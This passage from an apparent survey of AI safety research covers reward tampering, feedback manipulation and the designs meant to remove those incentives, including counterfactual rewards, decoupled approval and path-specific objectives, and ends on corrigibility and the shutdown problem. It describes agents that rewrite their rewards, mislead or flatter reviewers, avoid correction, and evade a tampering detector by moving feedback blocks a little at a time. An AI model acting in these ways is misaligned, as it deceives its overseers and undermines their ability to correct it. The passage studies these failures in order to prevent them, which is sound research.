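*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives a related diagram in which the reward function itself can change. Each step *t* has a state $S_t$, an action $A_t$, a reward $R_t$ and an *implemented* reward function $\Theta_t$, which is the one the system is running. It may differ from the *intended* reward function, $\Theta_*$. The reward is $R_t = R(S_t; \Theta_t)$. The next implemented function, $\Theta_{t+1}$, depends on the current one, the intended one, the state and the agent's action, so the diagram covers both the human's corrections and any interference by the agent.

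The designers want the agent to earn reward by improving the world, along the path $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$. But there is a second path,

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2,$$

along which the agent earns reward by changing how the system scores the world. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call this reward function tampering. It includes rewriting the code that computes the reward, and also *feedback tampering*, which means influencing the human updates that train the reward function. In one of their hypothetical examples, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to send itself an update that always pays the maximum.

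Their running example is a grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function rewards rocks. A user stands near the agent's starting point and corrects the function if the agent passes by. The agent can also stand on two tiles that flip the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. An agent that maximizes the reward it receives sets both rewards to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

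### Scoring plans with the current reward function

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues trace one solution to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was designing programs that could rewrite their own code. When the agent chooses an action at step *k*, it scores all the future states it expects with the reward function in force at that moment. It maximizes

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k) \quad \text{instead of} \quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t),$$

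where *m* is the last step. For the first action, this removes the arrows $\Theta_2 \to R_2$ and $\Theta_3 \to R_3$ and replaces them with arrows from $\Theta_1$, which the agent cannot change because it is already in place. The method is called *current-reward-function optimisation*.

This leaves another path. If the function changes at step 2, the agent will choose its second action to serve the new function. The agent at step 1 can foresee this, which gives the path

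$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3.$$

An agent that takes this into account has a reason to protect its reward function from change, so that its later self will share its present goal. In the grid, it avoids correction by walking around the user, and it collects rocks. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call it a *TI-considering* agent, where TI stands for time-inconsistency.

A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if all its later actions would also serve the present reward function. This removes the information link $\Theta_2 \to A_2$ from the diagram it plans with, so no path runs from $\Theta_2$ to any reward it maximizes. In the grid, the agent has no reason to avoid the user, who corrects the reward function as the agent passes, and the agent then collects diamonds. But it has no reason to seek the user out either, so it would keep collecting rocks if the user stood in a far corner.

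The result for TI-ignoring agents depends on two assumptions, each represented by a missing arrow in the diagram. The reward function must be *private*, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. It must also be *state-based*, meaning it scores the state of the world and not whichever reward function is in force later. The TI-considering result needs a third assumption, that the reward function gives no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise the agent might alter the function to see how the user reacts.

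It is hard to guarantee that the agent's reward function stays private under close oversight. An overseer who inspects the function and intervenes when it looks wrong creates an arrow from $\Theta_t$ to later states. The agent could then gain by having a function that looks right. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent changes its function to convince others that it will cooperate. They do not expect the assumptions to hold fully in many settings, and recommend judging case by case how much the failures matter.

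A diagram may also fail to show a safety feature that is part of the agent's calculations. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) describes an agent that receives changes to its utility function through an input terminal and has an added safety layer. The same diagram fits this agent and a baseline agent without the layer equally well.

### Learning that the agent cannot steer

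A TI-ignoring agent accepts corrections but does not plan for them. An agent that learns its reward function could behave the same way, provided it cannot choose what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the danger of such a choice with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts whatever goal the parent names. Becoming a banker is worth 10 if banking is the goal, and becoming a doctor is worth 1 if medicine is the goal. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing which parent to ask.

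In the diagram, the agent's policy affects the history of actions and observations, and the history determines the reward function. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment and the history just provides evidence about those facts. The diagram then has no arrow from the history to the reward function. For example, if a child's parents always agree, asking either one tells the child which of two worlds it is in.

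Armstrong and colleagues also define a weaker condition. A process is *unriggable* if the agent's policy cannot change the average reward function it expects to learn. Suppose the parents answer independently and each is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor". The child expects the same mixture of goals whichever parent it asks, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because in the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", the child's goal depends on which parent it asks, and no fact about that world settles which goal is right.

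An unriggable process can still have bad results. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the goal so that it aims for its own side to lose. Either way, it has an even chance of wanting white to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses the goal because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

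Armstrong and colleagues prove that if the set of possible environments is rich enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same optimal behaviour. For the chess game, one counterpart is a world in which reversing the goal would also make the coin land the other way. The agent's final goal is then fixed, and its choice only changes which side it plays, but it still loses on purpose. Removing the arrow from the agent to the reward function therefore does not ensure that the reward function is sensible.

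A riggable process can also lead the agent to accept a loss under every goal it is considering. Suppose that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career turns out to be right. The child who knows both answers still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father.

### Learning the human's preferences directly

One way to build an uninfluenceable process is to make the reward depend on the human's intended reward function, $\Theta_*$, and treat feedback purely as evidence about it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call this *direct learning*. In the diagram, arrows from $\Theta_*$ to the rewards replace those from the implemented reward function. Feedback can then affect the reward only through the agent's later actions, so the agent's only possible reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative about $\Theta_*$.

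This result needs versions of the same three assumptions. The feedback must not affect the world directly, must not give information about how the world will develop, and must not enter the reward.

The hard part is telling the agent how to interpret feedback. Suppose it considers two possible goals equally likely, and an unpressured human picks the right one 90% of the time. After an unpressured verdict, the agent should believe in the chosen goal with probability 0.9. If the agent has pressured the human into the verdict, the human would have said the same thing under either goal, so the agent's belief should stay at 0.5. An agent whose designers assumed that every verdict is 90% reliable would move to 0.9 anyway. It cannot discover the mistake from experience, because it never observes $\Theta_*$ or the resulting rewards. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues point out that the common assumption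 that people pursue their goals roughly rationally does not describe feedback the agent has corrupted.

The agent may also wrongly judge a correction to be uninformative, in which case it will ignore it. An agent that wants informative feedback may go too far to get it, for example by forcefully interrogating the user.

### Counterfactual reward functions

Another way to build an uninfluenceable process is to use the reward function that the human would have produced if the agent had behaved differently. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a reward function written in an envelope. If the agent must maximize whatever is written there in an hour, it can write its own reward function. Doing so doesn't change the agent's goal if it must instead maximize what someone would have written had nobody switched it on.

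To draw this, the analyst makes two copies of the diagram, one for what actually happens and one for what would happen under a fixed policy that the designers consider safe. Each reward comes from applying the safe copy's reward function to the actual states. No arrows run from the actual reward function to the rewards, and the agent's actual actions cannot affect the safe copy. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the safe policy could be to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user responds can predict that the user would then have switched the reward to diamonds, so it collects diamonds.

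Everitt, Kumar and colleagues apply the idea to a system that answers questions about the future. If people act on its answers, it can earn reward by making them come true. For example, it could predict that a company's shares will be worthless within a week, and if investors trust it enough, the prediction may bankrupt the company. A *counterfactual oracle* instead earns reward for how accurate its answer would have been if nobody had read it, which removes the path from the answer through its readers to the reward.

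Armstrong and colleagues tested the counterfactual method in a small grid based on the career example. Money lies one step north of the agent and a stethoscope one step south. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The safe policy is to ask the mother, so her answer counts as the correct goal. The standard agent adopts the goal named by the first parent it asks, and if it asks nobody, it maximizes an equal mix of the two goals. The table shows each agent's reward, measured by the goal the mother names.

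| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Standard agent's reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say, but banking becomes its goal only if it asks her. In the second row, it avoids asking because the answer would make the money worthless to it. When the parents always agree, the two agents behave identically and earn 5.2.

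The method does not require designers to specify how to interpret feedback, but it assumes that the agent can learn how the human responds and that the human would respond in the same way in both copies. Its main drawback for an overseer is that the agent can ignore a genuine correction. If the agent does something nobody foresaw and the human changes the reward function in response, the agent may disregard the change because the human would not have made it under the safe policy.

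Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers of an uninfluenceable process must settle a great deal in advance. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent learns by an uninfluenceable process but is TI-ignoring about changes to the process itself. The user can then replace the process if it causes trouble, and the agent has no reason to resist.

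### Approval for an action the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) changes how the agent collects feedback, whereas the designs so far change what it maximizes. A human rates how good an action would be overall, including its long-term effects, so the agent only needs to pick the action with the highest approval at each step. To collect these ratings, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy at each step, carries out one, and asks the human to rate the other. Training uses only that rating.

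For example, suppose the human gives working an approval of 1 and pressing a button an approval of 0, but pressing the button adds 10 to the next rating. If the human rates the action the agent took, pressing scores 10 and working scores 1, so the agent learns to press. Now suppose the agent presses with probability *p* and the human instead rates an independently drawn action. The average rating is then 1 + 10*p* for working and 10*p* for pressing. Working scores 1 more for any *p*, so training favours it.

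The general proof follows the same reasoning. Let δ be the human's true rating of the queried action *k* in state *s*, and *c* the amount that tampering adds. In a policy gradient method, which adjusts the probability of each action in proportion to its feedback, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}[(\delta + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)] = \mathbb{E}[\delta\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)].$$

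The last term splits into two factors because the query is independent of the action that caused the tampering. The second factor is zero because the probabilities of the actions add up to 1. The tampering therefore has no effect on the average update.

Uesato and colleagues base their argument on the learning rule rather than a diagram. In a diagram, the change would split one action node into two, the queried action and the action the agent takes. The queried action would affect the rating only through the human's judgement of it, with no arrow to the corruption of the rating. The action the agent takes would still affect the world and could still corrupt the rating.

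The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples for reward. The agent receives feedback through a pair of blocks. The distance between them represents the feedback's value, so the agent can change its own feedback by moving them. A pre-trained network stands in for the human and does not penalize tampering. The table shows results after training on the main task.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average reward from the task |
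|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Policy gradient, approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient, decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Q-learning, approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Rewards the agent could not tamper with | 6% | 14.8 |

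The decoupled policy gradient agent disturbed the blocks no more often than an agent that had nothing to gain from moving them. The detector row shows the weakness of relying on penalties. The detector had caught all the tampering by an earlier agent. But an agent trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The decoupled Q-learning agent needs a correction for how often it asks about each action. Without the correction, tampering rose from 12% to 19%, and Uesato and colleagues describe a case in which the uncorrected agent settles on a policy of tampering. The feedback is the same with and without the correction, so an analyst who draws it as the utility node would get the same diagram for two systems that learn different things.

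The method relies on the human accurately judging actions whose results they never see, which may be harder than judging what happened. The proof also assumes that tampering raises the rating of every action equally. Uesato and colleagues consider this too strong for many real settings, because some actions may raise only their own ratings. In the example, suppose that pressing the button persuades the human that pressing buttons is good, and adds 10 only to ratings of pressing. The average rating is then 1 for working and 10*p* for pressing, so training favours working only while the agent presses less than 10% of the time. A persuasive agent is likely to affect a human in this way, because although flattery may raise every rating, an argument for a course of action raises the rating of that course in particular.

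*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) raises the same concern about systems that communicate in language, which can be an effective way to manipulate human judgement. It suggests that people could penalize manipulative language if one person talked to the agent and another evaluated what it said. This removes the direct arrow from the conversation to the evaluator's opinion. But the evaluator still has to read what the agent said, so the proposal works only if the evaluator isn't manipulated too.

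### Changing what the reward is based on

An agent can also corrupt the information that reaches the reward function without changing the function itself. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues add a node for the relationship between the world and what the reward function observes. In their example, the agent can attach pictures of diamonds to its own camera, and the reward function counts them as real. The path runs from the action, through this relationship and the observation, to the reward. In the same way, an agent can mislead a human who rates its work from a camera feed.

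One remedy is to base the reward on the whole history of actions and observations, so that the reward function can take into account that the agent attached the pictures. A suitable reward function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, because the function could reward the agent for following that policy. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues acknowledge that it would usually be easier to program the policy directly.

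The other remedy is to base the reward on the agent's own beliefs about the world, since an agent that attached the pictures knows they are not diamonds. This removes the arrow from the observation to the reward, although observations still inform the agent's beliefs. The agent could still gain by changing how it forms beliefs, so it has to plan in the TI-ignoring way with respect to those changes. The designers must also read its beliefs correctly, or the agent may reach beliefs that the reward function wrongly counts as success.

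### Assistance and debate

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an assistance framework, a human and an agent act in the same environment and maximize the same rewards, but only the human knows what the rewards are. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues' diagram of this framework represents the human's actions as decision nodes. The agent observes these actions, which help determine the next state. The human's preferences have arrows directly to the rewards, whereas in reward modelling they affect the rewards only through the feedback.

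Assistance is therefore a form of direct learning, and an agent earns no reward by tricking the human into signalling approval. The agent may still have a reason to influence the human's actions, because they change the shared environment, but the rewards it would be pursuing are the human's own. This protection depends on the agent interpreting the human's behaviour correctly, which becomes critical when the human tries to switch it off.

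Debate is meant for questions whose answers people cannot check, such as which policy would give the world a healthy climate in 100 years. Two systems each propose an answer and argue for it, and the one that convinces the user gets the reward. In the diagram, both systems' statements influence the user's judgement, which determines both rewards. Each system has a control incentive on the judgement, and the designers cannot remove that path without removing the reward for winning. The only safeguard is that the other system gains by exposing a bad argument. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues note that this gives the user a powerful way to find faults in an answer but does not guarantee that the winning answer is correct.

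## Objectives that ignore effects passing through the overseer

In a debate, the agent can earn reward only by convincing the user, so an objective that ignored the user's judgement would give it nothing to optimise. Other agents can earn reward without influencing anyone. A content recommender gets some clicks by finding posts that suit a user's current tastes, and others by changing those tastes. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to train an agent on only the first kind of effect. Manipulating the user would still produce clicks, but training would not reward the agent for them.

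### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the environment *delicate* if it is both subtle, meaning it is hard to write a reward for, and manipulable, meaning deliberate actions can easily harm it. A person's political beliefs are an example. Few designers would want to write down which beliefs a recommender should encourage, and a system that set out to change those beliefs could do a lot of damage.

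A state can be subtle for several reasons. Its values may have no defensible ranking, as with political views, or designers may not trust themselves to describe the ranking. Sometimes they cannot enforce it. For example, if the delicate state is the code that computes the reward, altered code may no longer penalize the alteration. The law may also forbid the reward, since rewarding a trading system for moving an asset's price could amount to market manipulation. Or designers may want to keep roles separate, much as a judge applies the law without weighing the political consequences. A reviewer's decision fits this last case, because a reviewer is of little use as a check on an agent that is working towards a particular verdict.

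Leaving the delicate state out of the reward function does not remove the agent's incentive to influence it. Suppose a designer rewards an agent for finished work, and the reward does not depend directly on the reviewer. The agent can finish the work only if the reviewer lets the task continue, so it still gains by influencing the reviewer.

Removing the agent's reason to influence a delicate state makes the agent safe only if the state is *stable*, meaning that actions aimed at something else are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right places but would stay shut if used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people cope with influence from many directions. One example of ordinary behaviour with bad results can show that a state is unstable, but nobody has a general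 way to prove that a state is stable.

### The path-specific objective

The method uses *path-specific effects*, which Pearl defined in 2001. In the reviewer example with paperwork, the default report is "fine". Switching to "problem" lowers the agent's utility by 1.1, of which 1 comes through the reviewer and 0.1 comes from the paperwork, along the direct arrow D → U. The direct effect is the change in utility when the paperwork office reacts to "problem" while the reviewer reacts to "fine". The agent then gets 0.9, which is 0.1 less than under the default.

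The analyst chooses a set of arrows, G′, along which effects should count. To compare an action *a* with a default action $\bar a$, the analyst lets the effects of *a* pass along the arrows in G′, while all other arrows carry the values they would have under $\bar a$. The resulting change in the outcome is the path-specific effect. An agent's *path-specific objective* (PSO) scores an action by its path-specific effect on total reward. Later actions also affect that reward, so the calculation assumes they follow a fixed policy π, the one the agent currently expects to use.

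Farquhar and colleagues apply this to a decision process with many steps. They split the state at step *t* into a delicate state $Z_t$ and a *robust* state $S_t$, which covers everything else. Each can affect the other at the next step, and both can affect the reward. To form G′, they cut the arrows $A_t \to Z_{t+1}$ and $S_t \to Z_{t+1}$ from the present step onwards. They cut the second kind of arrow because the agent could otherwise influence the delicate state by changing the robust state first.

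Their Proposition 1 has two parts. The first is that G′ admits no instrumental control incentive on any delicate state. This follows at once from the path criterion, because no directed path leads from the action to a delicate state. The second part gives a formula for the objective:

$$\mathcal{U}^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a} = \mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,a,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}} + \text{constant}$$

The first term on the right is a nested counterfactual. It is the total reward if the agent takes action *a* while the delicate states **Z** develop as they would have under the default action.

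To prove this, Farquhar and colleagues consider the model with the arrows cut, where every function that took the actual delicate state as an input takes $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ instead and nothing else changes. The path-specific effect is the reward for *a* in this altered model minus the reward for $\bar a$. The second term is the same for every *a*, so it does not affect which action is best. An agent trained on the PSO therefore behaves like an ordinary reward-maximizer in a world where its actions cannot affect the delicate state. Its incentives come from the graph of that imagined world, but it acts in the real one, where the cut arrows still exist, so it can still change the delicate state as a side effect.

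### Estimating what would have happened

The objective requires a value for the delicate state under the default, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate it. The table also shows how they applied each one to users' preferences in a recommender simulation.

| Estimate | Value given to the delicate state | Suitable when | In the recommender simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | What it would become if a trusted policy chose the actions | Designers can simulate the whole system | Preferences after random recommendations |
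| State baseline | What a fixed rule predicts from the present state | Designers know how the state tends to change | Each user's favourite topic gains slightly at every step |
| Fixed state | A recorded value, such as the present one | Designers can record it and expect little change | Preferences at the start |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled of the three approaches and regard the other two as heuristics. Several designs that cut the path from feedback to reward are special cases of these approaches. For example, freezing a preference model is a fixed-state estimate, and using a counterfactual reward function is a policy baseline.

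The estimate must not depend on anything the action affects, because that would reopen the path. It also must not depend on the policy being trained, or the usual proofs that training converges no longer apply.

Experiments alone cannot provide the estimate when effects last more than one step. Suppose an agent's action changes a project file, the file affects both the reviewer and the agent's pay, and only the effect on pay is supposed to count. To calculate that effect, the pay office must respond to the changed file while the reviewer responds to the file as it would have been under the default, but on any one task the file has only one set of contents. Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2005 that the effect cannot be identified from experiments when a variable like this lies on both a counted path and an excluded one.

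A simulator avoids this problem because it can run both actions with the same random draws. Outside a simulator, designers must make further assumptions that no experiment can check. A poor estimate can make the agent choose badly, but it does not bring back the control incentive as long as the estimate is independent of the agent's action.

The method also depends on drawing the right graph, but the right graph for a given training setup is often ambiguous or counterintuitive, according to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023). Farquhar and colleagues add that psychological states such as beliefs are hard to observe.

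### The barging agent

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 because the ice cream melts before the agent arrives. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns no reward itself but clears the short path. The delicate state in this example is the person's position.

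An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, for a total reward of 10. To measure how bad this is, Farquhar and colleagues also calculate a corrected return that subtracts 11 for barging, which gives the ordinary agent 10 − 11 = −1. The method is meant for cases where nobody knows how to write such a penalty, though in this simple setting designers could add it to the reward.

An agent trained on the PSO with a fixed-state estimate plans as if the person will stay where they are, blocking the short way. Under that assumption, barging and then taking the short way scores 0. The long way scores 1, so the agent takes it.

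The third row of the table shows an agent that takes a random action 10% of the time and so sometimes barges by accident.

| Agent | Behaviour | Average reward | Average corrected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| PSO | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| PSO with 10% random actions | Takes the long way, or the short way after an accident | 1.43 | 0.9 |

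If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent plans with the person there and takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as desirable in many cases, because the agent adapts to events it did not cause on purpose. An agent that kept to the long way after an accident would have a lower corrected return. A drawback of this indifference is that the objective would give the agent no reason to pull the person out of the water, even if it could.

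*Maximizing a Quantity While Ignoring Effect Through Some Channel* (Taylor, 2016) formalized an earlier version of the idea, suggested by Chris Olah, for single-step decisions. This version handled outside events less well. The agent chooses the action that would be best if the channel responded to a separate action drawn from the agent's own policy. This is close to a policy baseline with the agent's own policy as the default.

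A comment on Taylor's post describes a case where this goes wrong. A fair coin decides whether somebody will press a button. The agent sees the coin and then makes either a paperclip, worth 3 only if the person presses the button, or a staple, worth 2 only if they do not. An agent that acted on the coin would average 2.5. But an agent that ignores its effect through the button gives the press probability one half whatever the coin shows, so it always makes paperclips and averages 1.5. It ignores the coin's evidence about the press as well as its own influence on the press. The 2022 method can avoid this mistake because its policy baseline starts from the current state, which can include the coin.

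### The recommender simulation

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in a simulation that David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike built in 2020. Small neural networks choose which of 10 types of article to show to each of 10 types of user, and receive a reward of 1 for every click. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often, and users become more interested in any topic they see. Every 10 steps, copies of the most successful networks replace the least successful ones. This selection favours networks that have made their users more predictable, even though no single recommendation is rewarded for doing so.

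Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as robust, because they thought a service may earn loyalty by being good but should not try to change tastes. They then used the PSO to score the networks and decide which to copy. In 100 runs with different random seeds, all three estimates slowed the drift in preferences by a similar amount, though the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Loyalty changed as much as it did without the method, as intended. Accuracy was also about the same, and training took less than 15% longer.

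The simulated users' preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the users grow fonder of whatever they see. An accurate recommender causes more drift because it repeatedly shows the same user the same topic. The simulation is unstable in Farquhar and colleagues' sense, and removing the incentive was not enough to make it safe.

The simulation also included an earlier remedy from Krueger and colleagues, which moves the networks between groups of users so that a network cannot benefit from having changed its own users. This reduced drift at first by slowing learning, but later it made the networks more accurate, and drift ended up higher.

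The results support the claim that the objective removes one cause of drift. They cannot show how much of the drift in real services comes from that cause, because the simulation's designers chose how quickly users' tastes change.

### Influence without an incentive

Armstrong and Gorman (2021) had already argued in *Counterfactual Control Incentives* that removing a path may not change the agent's behaviour. They were criticizing the fixed-state version of the method, in which the recommender scores posts by predicted clicks from a user with unchanged opinions.

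One example is an algorithm that picks opponents for new players of a mobile game and earns money when players buy weapons. A beginner initially knows that a cheap longsword is as good as a flashy, expensive weapon. After losing to a skilled player with the expensive weapon, the beginner may conclude that it is the key to winning and buy it. The designers want to remove the algorithm's incentive to change how the beginner ranks the weapons, so they have it predict purchases as if the ranking had stayed the same.

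This works if the expensive weapon is also a sword. Either opponent then teaches the beginner that swords are useful, so the opponents differ only in their effect on the ranking. Under the original ranking, the beginner would buy the cheaper sword, so the algorithm gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the expensive one.

Suppose the expensive weapon is a mace. A beginner who loses to a mace overrates maces and also starts to learn how to fight with one. The algorithm has to predict what a player would buy if they had learned about maces but still ranked the two weapons equally. It has never seen such a player, because the two changes always happen together. One model that fits the data attributes mace purchases to the changed ranking, and the method works with this model. Another fits equally well but attributes them to the new skill. With that model, the algorithm predicts a mace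 purchase even when the ranking is held fixed, so it keeps matching beginners with mace users.

Armstrong and Gorman expect this problem whenever the protected variable shares information with a variable that the designers left unprotected. Collecting more data may not help much. Any players who learn about maces without changing their ranking are likely to be odd cases, such as an artist who buys the mace for its looks, and the algorithm would base its treatment of everyone on them.

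In the comments on the post, the framework's developers agreed that an agent can still influence a variable with no control incentive, and said they had added "instrumental" to the term partly to make this clear. One person replied that the problem is more dangerous than a side effect, because the agent can learn to act just as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. Another suggestion was to protect further variables, such as the player's skill. Protecting each one removes another way for the agent to pursue its goal, and if every available action changes people's opinions, no choice of objective will prevent that change.

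Farquhar and colleagues accept that a recommender can change a user's beliefs even if it has no incentive to. In their example, the content a user would find most interesting also happens to be radicalizing, so the recommender would still show it.

### Treating the reviewer's decision as delicate

In the plain example, X → D → H → U, the reviewer's choice H seems a natural thing to protect. If the default report is "fine", the agent calculates its reward as if the reviewer had read "fine", so the task continues and both reports score 1. With a truthful default, both reports score 1 when the work is sound and 0 when it is flawed. Under either default the agent is indifferent between the two reports, so it no longer has a reason to deceive the reviewer but also has no reason to inform them.

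Rewarding the agent for sound work does not restore its incentive to inform the overseer. An ordinary agent that receives a reward of 1 for continued sound work and −1 for continued flawed work reports flaws to avoid the penalty. If H is delicate, the agent ignores that its report could stop the flawed work, so the penalty has no effect on what it reports.

An indifferent agent may be worse than one with an incentive to influence the reviewer, because a small incentive can decide what it reports. Suppose the agent also loses 0.1 to paperwork whenever it reports "problem". An ordinary agent loses 0.1 by admitting a flaw and 1 by hiding it, so it reports honestly and earns 0.8 − 0.02 = 0.78 on average. The PSO counts only the report's effect on paperwork, so an agent trained on it always reports "fine" and actually earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. It misleads the reviewer about every flaw,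 although it has no incentive to influence the reviewer.

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, note that an agent trained this way will not persuade, teach or coordinate with a person. They tested it in two small signalling games. In the game where the agent could earn reward only by informing the other player, it learned nothing.

The loss is therefore acceptable when the overseer does not depend on the agent for information and the agent can earn its reward in another way. For example, an agent that writes software can earn reward when the software passes its tests. Its effect on the project maintainer's opinion is a by-product, so giving it no credit for that effect does little harm. The method is a poor fit for an agent whose job is to report to a reviewer. If the agent's reward depends only on the reviewer's choice, the method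 removes its incentive to do the job, and if somebody can check its reports and reward it for accuracy, there is no path through the reviewer to remove. The method is also unsuitable for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose purpose is to change the person who uses it.

A designer can sometimes keep the agent's incentive to inform by protecting something narrower than the decision, such as the reviewer's caution. Suppose the reviewer stops one in five tasks even after a "fine" report, but a flattering report removes this caution. The agent again earns 1 for continued sound work and −1 for continued flawed work, and there is no paperwork. An ordinary agent reports flaws honestly and flatters the reviewer about sound work, which raises its average from 0.64 to 0.8. If the designer treats the reviewer's caution as delicate and makes a plain report the default, flattery no longer raises the agent's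 score. Hiding a flaw scores −0.8 and admitting it scores 0, so the agent still has a reason to report flaws.

This version still requires an estimate of what a cautious reviewer would do after reading a flattering report. If flattery always removes caution, the records contain no such reviewer. Flattering reports may also contain more detail about the work, and then Armstrong and Gorman's problem returns. A model trained on the records could attribute the reviewer's approval to the detail, and the agent would then keep writing long, flattering reports.

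### Disputes over the default, and later alternatives

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) places the method among objectives that judge outcomes by the attitudes a person would have had without the system. In one of its examples, a system can either show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100 and being left alone at 10. If he becomes a conspiracy theorist, those ratings become 100 and −100. An agent that adds up the ratings he holds at each of three steps scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 by showing him conspiracy theories and 30 by doing nothing, so it converts him. An agent that uses the attitudes he would have had otherwise scores −300 by converting him and 30 by doing nothing, so it leaves him alone.

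Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and a personal trainer app can nudge her to exercise. She does not want a nudge now, but she is glad of it once she is exercising. By the same calculation, the agent does not nudge her. Many people would want the agent to protect Bob and encourage Diana, but the numbers are the same in both cases. Farquhar and colleagues likewise describe choosing what counts as delicate as a complicated ethical decision.

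The default can also preserve the wrong attitudes. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers record his preferences, a fixed-state estimate rewards the agent for showing him more conspiracy theories, which keeps him as he is.

Even a baseline that follows the person's natural development can lead the agent to change the person. Derek, another of Carroll and colleagues' characters, dreams of being a poet but would not pursue it by himself, and he would hate the life if he had it. Left alone, he would go on wanting it, so an agent that judges by those wishes pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he then rates it −10 at every step. By the path criterion, the agent has no control incentive on Derek's attitudes, because they change only as a side effect of making him a poet. Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition, which counts an incentive for influence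 whenever every optimal policy makes attitudes develop differently than they would under inaction.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is also hard to define. It might mean sending the reviewer no report, but a reviewer who receives nothing may stop the task or start asking questions, so silence can influence them too.

Later researchers have also tried to limit influence without a default. *MONA* (2025) uses the same path criterion to show that an agent trained to look only one step ahead has no control incentive on later states. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers a cap on influence. It models an adviser that has a reason to build reliance because it receives extra approval for the same answer when the user relies on it. The more weight the adviser puts on the future, the more influence it gains. Its influence levels off at 1/3 of the maximum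 when it discounts each successive round by a factor of 0.6, and at 8/9 when the factor is 0.9. A cap that leaves room for some reliance does not remove the adviser's incentive to build it, but removing the extra approval does.

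## A human who may ask the agent to shut down

In the earlier examples, the reviewer could always stop the task. A more capable system might continue after being told to stop. For example, a chatbot could open a new window and resume a conversation after the user ends it. The overseer of such a system needs the agent not to distort the request to stop, and to follow it.

In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues called an AI system *corrigible* if it tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to correct it or turn it off. Such a system also does not try to deceive or manipulate them, keeps safety measures such as shutdown buttons working, and builds no new systems that escape their control. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, turn part of this idea into a diagram that they call a *shutdown problem*. It contains a directed path

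$$D_1 \dashrightarrow H \dashrightarrow D_2 \dashrightarrow S \dashrightarrow U,$$

where the dashed arrows allow for other nodes in between. The agent makes a first decision, $D_1$, which can affect the human's request, $H$. It then makes another decision, $D_2$, about whether to comply. $S$ records whether the system has shut down, including any subagents (other AI systems that it has set to work on its behalf). For both $H$ and $S$, the value 0 means "shut down". $U$ is now the human's utility, and the agent's training objective may be something else.

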